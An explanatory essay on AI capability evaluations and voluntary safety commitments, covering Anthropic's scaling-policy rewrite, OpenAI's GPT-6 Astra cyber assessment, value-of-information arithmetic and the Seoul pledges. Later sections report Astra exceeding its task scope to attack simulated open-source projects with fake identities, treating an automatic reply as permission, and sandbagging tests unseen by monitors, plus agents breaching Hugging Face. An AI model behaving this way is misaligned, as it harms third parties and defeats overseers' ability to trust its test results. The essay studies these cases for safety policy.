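The protections included classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, along with bug bounties for people who found ways past them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that these measures met the standard. Karnofsky, who was advising the company on the policy at the time, later wrote that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its scaling policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into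 the company's products and keep their running costs low, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. A public commitment gave busy departments a shared reason to cooperate. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly. Some staff believed the standard required Anthropic to protect the weights from theft even by technical employees authorised to access them, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic settled the matter in the same month as the release, when version 2.2 of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, critics made the related charge that the company had changed an earlier promise. One commenter there asked whether Anthropic had technically broken any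 promise, since it had not declared the threshold crossed.

Opus 4 is the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. Anthropic had promised more than a year earlier to add protections if test results became worrying, and when they did, it released the model with those protections in place. But this was a favourable case, because Anthropic described the cost as reasonable and the protections delayed the release only briefly, if at all.

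### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026, one of which was the difficulty of knowing when a model had crossed a threshold, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not use those tests to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a slow laboratory trial, presumably Active Site's, and found the results ambiguous.

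Karnofsky's paper warned in 2024 that easy tests would give neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. He proposed limit evals as a remedy, but one that takes a year gives results about last year's models, which cannot settle whether to release a particular model next month.

Another reason was that the American government had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act. The protections for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would betray the purpose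 of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for the weapons threshold and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The more demanding measures, such as security against state attackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will grade itself against the safety goals in a published roadmap, but missing one does not stop a release.

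The new policy still includes a narrow promise to delay. It applies to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic first defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong safety argument. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions now depend on rivals as well as on the model. A developer cannot test a competitor's secret model as it can its own, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold.

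Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, makes the AI research threshold more precise. The threshold would be crossed if the rate of progress doubled. For example, if developers normally use three times as much compute each year and find algorithms that are three times as efficient, the effective gain is 9, and doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

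This definition is clearer than the one it replaced, but a model would meet it later. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for each model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. But two weeks after the statement, the new policy removed the formal threshold, just as Anthropic was struggling to tell whether a model had crossed it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year, so Opus 4.6 did not cause it.

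Karnofsky thought the old policy was harmful partly because he felt enormous pressure under it to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track. If Anthropic had declared a higher threshold crossed, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, of little benefit to the public. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He expected staff to find it easier to describe a risk honestly if admitting it did not automatically stop the company's work.

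Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, examined three options for Anthropic. It could have paused as promised, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise but used an exception that had been in the policy from the start. The first version of the policy limited this exception to an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it to cover cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the danger. The third option, which Williams and Freund preferred, was to drop the promise and explain why.

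They reached that view after changing their minds. At first they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a public promise to pause makes danger harder to ignore. They were less troubled than some because they had never thought a pause likely, and they came to value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the reports. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

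### "If-then commitments are dead"

Oliver Habryka drew a much harsher conclusion from the same events, writing in February 2026 that "if-then commitments are dead." In his account, people worried about AI in 2023 could either ask governments to slow AI development directly or seek conditional promises from people who did not yet believe in the danger. He says most of the talent and money, including the organisations that build evaluations, went to the second option. He wrote that no company or country had really signed on, that the few that tried anything similar regretted it, and that there were no clear capability tests to attach a promise to.

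He was also angry about how Anthropic had presented its policy. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. GovAI's analysts partly agreed with both, since the exception was in the text but Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding.

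Karnofsky agreed that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and that some of the original hopes for scaling policies now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen rules requiring developers to report training runs above a certain size, but no willingness to limit the size. He added that interest in evaluations predated if-then commitments, that evaluations had always attracted more resources, and that they have "a variety of potential benefits that don't rely on if-then commitments".

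Habryka answered that he was defending measures such as legal liability for harm, as in a failed Californian bill, and limits on building data centres, which some members of Congress supported, rather than a sudden pause. He accepted that METR's interest in evaluations predated scaling policies, but recalled that evaluations became fashionable to work on at the same time as the policies, and largely because of them. He added that no one had worked out how a law could take effect when a model passed a capability test.

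Karnofsky and Habryka were partly measuring different things. Karnofsky judged success by what companies and legislators had done on testing and protection, while Habryka judged it by whether anything had slowed AI development. Habryka's statement that no company signed on is too strong, since GovAI counted eleven that followed Anthropic in adopting similar frameworks, and one such promise took effect with Opus 4. His statement is much closer to the truth for promises to stop. Even Hubinger, whose 2023 case depended on policies turning into regulation, wrote during the 2026 debate that this had become extremely unlikely and that people should give his original argument less weight.

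Karnofsky has a personal stake, since he works at Anthropic and led the rewrite. But other evidence supports his claim that evaluations have independent value. AISI's test of Mythos Preview and the Active Site trial were both informative, and neither depended on anyone having made a commitment. If Habryka is right that if-then commitments are dead, defenders of evaluations lose only one of their arguments.

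### Whether measurement failed, or the willingness to act

Tests left Anthropic unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, and the company then withdrew the promise to pause that depended on the answer. A simple calculation suggests that better tests would not have saved that promise. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, B the harm that a response would prevent if it does, and C the total downside of responding. Responding is worthwhile if p × B > C, or equivalently if p > C/B.

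For the ASL-3 protections, C was modest. If C/B is 5%, a developer should act on a 10% suspicion, so a test that cannot rule out the capability is enough to justify the protections. For a pause by one company, C is very large, and B is small if rivals keep going and release similar models. Once C is larger than B, no probability is high enough to justify a pause, because p cannot exceed 100%. By Anthropic's reasoning, even a perfect test showing that its model was dangerous would not by itself have justified pausing alone. Karnofsky similarly wrote that getting responsible developers to slow down while others continue was never part of the model as he saw it.

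The promise to pause therefore failed mainly because governments and rivals, as well as Anthropic, lacked the will. B and C are also the company's own estimates, and billions of its dollars depend on them. An outsider might value the warning that a pause would send to the public more highly. Anthropic thinks the warning would have little effect while the evidence is ambiguous, and Karnofsky expected a lone pause to make the company look deluded.

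A pause by everyone would prevent far more harm than a pause by one company, but a government needs a reason to impose it. Anthropic had planned to use its test results to provide that reason, but found that it could not make a strong case. Nobody knows whether clearer results would have persuaded an American government that was already more interested in competition, because Anthropic never had clear results to show. The tests did work well enough as a trigger for protections that a company could afford.

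The pressure Karnofsky described is also a problem for the claim that tests make commitments possible, because a commitment can make the test less reliable. The worse the consequences of a result for a developer, the stronger its reasons to use weak elicitation, read an ambiguous score generously or move the threshold. One remedy is to drop the consequences, as Anthropic did. Another is to let someone who does not face them make the judgement. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry, with third parties deciding whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether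 to release the model.

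## GPT-6 Astra and the value of uncertain test results

In August 2026 OpenAI was as unsure about an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, as Anthropic had been about its own models. OpenAI restricted work on Astra before gathering better evidence, which makes sense only if a result too weak to prove danger can still improve a decision.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cyber ability. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

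OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, based on a few days of internal tests and the judgement of experts, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, though it had not found that it was. Even so, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use in which Astra could take actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

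OpenAI collected more evidence over the next 25 days and reported it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. All 20 were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws in V8 and used them in an attack.

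Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

The published evidence is strong but does not match the definition exactly. It describes one browser and one operating system in detail, but the first condition requires "many" critical systems. Experts also led the assessments, and a reader cannot tell how much they steered the model. OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence was close enough, as Anthropic had to judge its ambiguous biology results.

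*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, also reported a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges against real, current software, up from 14%, and 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. Astra still failed most of the medium challenges, so these figures would not have settled whether it was Critical.

Better evidence came in December, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built without planting a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the target in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it, which closely resembles OpenAI's second condition. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in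 five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

The network had automatic protection but no human defenders, some Windows security features were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the August alarm was false.

### What acting early cost

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It gave the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitors that can stop a task midway. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules on cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warned customers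 that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

The burden on development was larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) that it covers. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until engineers could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

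The test results explain only part of this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test, and both OpenAI's September account and Fortune (2026) attribute the two-week training pause to that attack. Astra's results led directly to the 7 August decision to hold back work on that model, and to the extra monitoring and restricted release. OpenAI might have taken less notice of a result it could not yet confirm if it had not just lost control of its agents.

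### What a noisy test is worth

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, because someone obtained a piece of evidence first. To calculate it, take the expected cost of the best choice without the evidence and subtract the expected cost of the best choice with it. All the numbers in the following example are invented:

- there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous;
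- releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 1,000;
- safeguards cost 50 and remove that loss completely;
- a test gives a false alarm on 10% of harmless models.

Without a test, the developer should always use safeguards, because using them has a loss of 50, while releasing the model without them has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

Now suppose the test has a sensitivity of 70% and the developer uses safeguards only after an alarm. There is a 7% chance that the model is dangerous and the test catches it, and a 9% chance that the model is harmless and the test raises an alarm. The developer therefore pays for safeguards 16% of the time, at an expected cost of 8. There is also a 3% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it, at an expected cost of 30. The total is 38, so the test is worth 12.

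The test is worth that much even though it misses three dangerous models in ten and most of its alarms are false, because it spares the developer the cost of safeguards on many harmless models. If running the test cost more than 12, the developer would do better to skip it and always use safeguards.

For a test of sensitivity s, the expected cost of following the result is:

50 × (0.1s + 0.09) + 1,000 × 0.1 × (1 − s) = 104.5 − 95s

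This equals 50 when s is about 57%. When s is lower, a clean result does not reduce the chance of danger enough to justify dropping the safeguards, which are worth keeping whenever that chance is above 50/1,000, or 5%.

| True sensitivity | Chance of danger after a clean result | Expected cost of following the test | Expected cost of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 19 | 19 |
| 70% | 3.6% | 38 | 38 |
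| 57% | 5.0% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 6.9% | 66.5 | 50 |

A developer that knows its test has a sensitivity of 40% ignores the result and uses safeguards, for a loss of 50. The test is then useless but harmless. A developer that believes the same test has a sensitivity of 70% drops the safeguards after every clean result. It expects an average loss of 38, but its actual average loss is 66.5, which is 16.5 more than if it had never tested. This false reassurance comes from the mistaken belief about the test, since a developer that knows how often a test errs can always choose to ignore it.

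Developers can rarely be sure of a test's sensitivity, s, because they have few models known to be dangerous to try it on. The expected cost is linear in s, so an unsure developer can use its average estimate. If it thinks 70% and 40% are equally likely, the average is 55%, the expected cost of following the test is 52.25, and it should keep the safeguards on. It would need to be about 58% sure of the higher figure before relying on the test.

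Real safeguards do not remove the whole loss either, as Astra's 91.5% refusal rate suggests. If they removed only 80% of it, using them every time would cost 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 70, while following a test with 70% sensitivity would cost 52. The test would be worth 18 instead of 12, because using safeguards every time would cost more than before. But if the test's sensitivity were only 40%, a developer who believed it was 70% and followed the test would face a cost of 74.5, compared with 70 without testing.

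### Alarms and clean results

False reassurance can do this damage only when a clean result removes a precaution that the developer would otherwise have taken. Suppose the chance of danger is 4% instead of 10%, with everything else as in the first example. Without a test, the developer would release the model without safeguards, because the expected loss of 40 is less than the 50 that safeguards cost. Following even the poor test, which has a sensitivity of 40%, lowers the expected cost to 29.6. A developer who overrates this test loses nothing, because after a clean result it releases the model without safeguards, as it would have done without the test.

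Astra resembles this second case. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol with the protections it thought right for a High model, and without the August tests it would presumably have treated Astra similarly. The tests raised an alarm, and OpenAI added protections. Poor sensitivity in the tests could not have made that decision worse, though a high rate of false alarms could have made it wasteful.

The alarm also gave time for more tests. If these had shown that Astra was well short of Critical, OpenAI could have lifted the restrictions and ended most of the burden they imposed. This is why steps that impose little burden and can be reversed are a good response to an uncertain result.

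Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations therefore have good reason to say that imperfect tests can be worth running before a risky release. Their case is weaker when a company uses a clean result to justify fewer protections, because that justification depends entirely on the test's sensitivity. OpenAI's decisions on Astra support the first use but provide very little evidence about the second.

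By the same arithmetic, with a sensitivity of 70% and the original costs, anyone who thinks the chance of danger is between about 0.7% and 14% should use safeguards after an alarm and drop them after a clean result. People who start at 1% and 13% should therefore act alike once they have seen the result. Someone who starts at 20% should use safeguards whatever the result, so for that person the test is a waste of money. Some of the campaigners who want a halt to AI development are probably in that position, which would explain why they have so little interest in better evaluations.

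### Reassurance about Astra's behaviour

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would use its abilities without permission. These tests measure inclination rather than capability, but the same arithmetic applies to clean results. The July attack gave OpenAI the idea for one of them. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the cyber test during which the attack happened, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of runs, and Astra tried in none.

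A broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks had similar results. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, monitors raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published a result that pointed the other way. It had tested Astra before release in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how the model went outside the scope of its security task and attacked simulated open-source projects, whose code many other programs reuse. It invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered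 malicious code.

Astra completed such a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This could count as better behaviour than attacking without asking, but the outcome for the simulated victims was no better.

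Both organisations could be right, because they put the models in different situations. Astra may have learned to leave a test's security systems alone without learning the general rule against attacking outsiders. AISI names the model's awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation of its testing. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better because it suspects a test. AISI thought Astra might attempt such attacks in reality, and noted that OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block them.

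OpenAI had qualified its own result before AISI published. A 9 September revision, listed in the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The system card also reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, so a low score from such a model is less reassuring than it seems.

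A developer that had trusted the planted-target test and removed its monitors would have made the error valued at 16.5 in the example. OpenAI kept monitors on every outside use in which Astra can operate tools, even though the monitoring takes significant computing power.

### The dispute over evidence standards

Lawmakers face the same choice with larger stakes and less control over the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, and if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people unprotected. People who accept this description still disagree about which mistake is worse.

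Some people want strong evidence of risk before governments adopt costly rules. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that the risks used to justify high-commitment policies "should meet a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do with other computer systems. Uplift studies measure something close to marginal risk.

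There are good reasons for the demand. Rules cost money and are hard to withdraw, and early guesses about danger can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, later dropped self-replication as a trigger for stronger protections. A law with the same trigger would have been harder to correct.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government that insists on strong evidence before it acts may never get any. They argue that companies hold much of the evidence and, without disclosure rules, release what suits them. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause.

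Casper and colleagues add that researchers favour whatever is easy to measure. Testers can easily check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias can persist in a model that passes. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics those companies have funded. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies demanded more certainty to delay rules long after the danger was clear. They also object that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

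A record without accidents can mislead in the same way as a weak test. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before its 1986 disaster, and that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes prove little, because even with a 28% chance of disaster on each launch, a shuttle would complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

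The two groups' proposals are closer than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 such goals. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to produce evidence rather than just wait for it. They propose encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to publish more about their safety practices, tracking harm after release, and protecting independent researchers from legal threats.

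The 2024 article also called for a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as particular model abilities, to policy responses. Casper and colleagues agreed with the aim but found the article's milestones "unworkably vague". A writer at Transformer thought the blueprint looked much like if-then commitments. He thought such commitments met the demand for evidence, but he conceded that the tests had to get much better. He also opposed writing specific triggers into law while so little was known about which abilities to look for, and preferred a law that would make companies publish commitments and keep to them.

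A single rule can express both groups' concerns. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose that an organisation act when its confidence that the action is warranted exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold in advance, based on the stakes and on how much worse one kind of error would be than the other. The safeguards in the invented example are worthwhile above a 5% chance of danger, but a measure that cost 500 and prevented the same loss would need a 50% chance. "A high evidentiary standard" therefore suits only the second measure. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out danger, which was a sensible standard for steps it could undo within weeks.

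The rule does not remove the disagreement, because people put different numbers into it, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply those numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability that highly advanced AI will cause a catastrophe are not meaningful because there is no past data to check them against. This objection is serious for the most extreme scenarios, and a formula could make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

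The starting estimate matters less for a decision such as OpenAI's, because a wide range of estimates leads to the same action once the test result is known. The consequences are also easier to estimate for a particular model and set of safeguards than for AI as a whole.

Requiring companies to test their models and publish the results is a light burden compared with restricting what they build, so it could satisfy even people who want strong evidence before strong measures. But Casper and colleagues' warning also applies to the results. A company that wants to avoid regulation can cite a clean test as proof that nobody needs protecting. A lawmaker who sees only the score cannot tell whether the test would have caught a dangerous model 70% of the time or 40%. If a rule made companies publish their scores but not how hard they had tried to draw out the model's abilities, the scores could falsely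 reassure lawmakers, as they did the developer in the example.

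## The Seoul commitments and the spread of testing before release

Testing before release spread between 2023 and 2026 mostly through voluntary promises, and outsiders can check which ones companies kept. Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations count it as a benefit in itself when companies accept that they ought to test. This expectation can take hold even while the tests are poor, because a company that cites a flawed test to defend a release has already accepted it.

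### How a norm of testing would work

Once most developers publish test results, people notice when a company publishes nothing, and that company has to explain itself.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a worrying test result when more companies publish reassuring ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of new models produce a worrying result and that companies always withhold those results. If only 10% of companies with reassuring results publish them, the chance that a silent company is hiding a worrying result is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%, barely above the 20% an outsider would have assumed anyway. If 90% of them publish, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%.

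The calculation leaves out innocent reasons for not publishing, such as a slow legal department. It also assumes that outsiders know when a report is due, so the norm needs an agreed time for publishing, such as the day of release. And people may come to expect only that a report exists, in which case a company can satisfy them with weak tests.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included evaluating their models and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). Before the Bletchley summit that November, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described if-then commitments, up to and including a pause, much like those METR had proposed in September.

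Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given AISI the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Access improved later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave AISI an early version of a model, and that Anthropic's outside testers used a connection that did not store their inputs or the model's answers.

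On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy. The companies undertook to:

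- assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without protections, and monitor how close a model is to them;
- in the extreme, not develop or release a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold;
- tell the public how they are carrying this out, and explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks.

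Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check than the Bletchley agreement, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

Other parts of the text are looser, and it sets no penalty for breaking the commitments. A company has to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It can withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or if the information's commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. It may also change its approach if it announces the change and gives its reasons.

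### Which signatories published a framework

In August 2024, METR compared the frameworks of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published a month after the Paris deadline, covered twelve frameworks. The December 2025 edition covered the same twelve.

Four more companies had joined the commitments by then, which made 20 signatories. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* allows a count:

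| | Signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories, May 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Later signatories | 4 | 2 (Magic and Nvidia) |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Of the six original signatories that fell short, Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework for severe risks. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

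The twelve documents also vary a great deal. METR checked each one for nine common elements. All twelve include measures against misuse after release, some form of internal or external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. The other six elements appear in fewer of the documents.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
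| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation, so that tests do not understate ability | 7 |

Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine elements. Five policies do not mention elicitation, which matters most when a test finds no dangerous capability. A company could fully comply with one of these policies while making little effort to draw out what its model can do.

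METR counted whether an element was present, which is little indication of its strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the content of all twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that an outsider often could not tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%.

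### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". The release did not include a model card, which is Google's name for a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that the card would follow when the model went into full production. Days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

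About two weeks after the release, on 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) compared the missing card with Google's promises to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul. TIME later reported that Google published an eight-page card on 16 April and a 17-page document on 28 April, 22 and 34 days after the release. The card had only a short passage on safety tests. The longer document described specific evaluations, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in it but did not name them.

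On 29 August, four months after the fuller document, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also covered. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

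Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It then told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after release.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls the release a clear violation, which the text of the commitments only partly supports. The commitments set no date for publishing test results for a particular model, and they don't oblige a company to give a government early access. Google also says that it tested the model before release, which nobody has disproved. But the commitments do require a company to explain whether outsiders took part, and Google did not say publicly that AISI had tested the model until five months after the release. Calling the product "experimental" is also a poor excuse when it was open to hundreds of millions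 of people, because a company that can decide what counts as a release can delay its report.

The episode shows a norm at work, since people quickly noticed the missing report and Google claimed to have kept its promise instead of arguing that a voluntary pledge created no obligation. It is harder to say whether the criticism hurried the report, because the first card appeared a week after Fortune's article but Google had already said that one was coming.

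Public attention was also uneven. OpenAI took the same 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, and when the parliamentarians wrote, xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

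### Loosened promises and silent developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers with the help of seven outside experts. It reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and that some had made theirs depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's dropped promise was therefore part of a wider retreat, and one reviewer thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

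A norm that depends on competitors' compliance is fragile. If four companies each promise strict protections only while the other three keep theirs, one company's departure frees the others from their promises, and a developer that never made a promise can have the same effect. The retreat also affects the central commitment in the Seoul text, in which companies agreed not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not contain.

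However, all four companies kept testing and publishing a framework. They abandoned the promise to stop if test results called for it, which was the most burdensome step a result could require. The norm has been much stronger for testing than for stopping, as one would expect if companies accept norms mainly when they are easy to follow.

Some developers have not taken even the easiest step, which is to publish a framework. When the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral still had not published one, 16 months after the deadline they had agreed to. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitments and had not published frameworks either. The institute gave all four an F for risk assessment. Chinese rules require developers to report unlawful AI content to the authorities, but the institute notes that these rules do not directly concern catastrophic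 risks.

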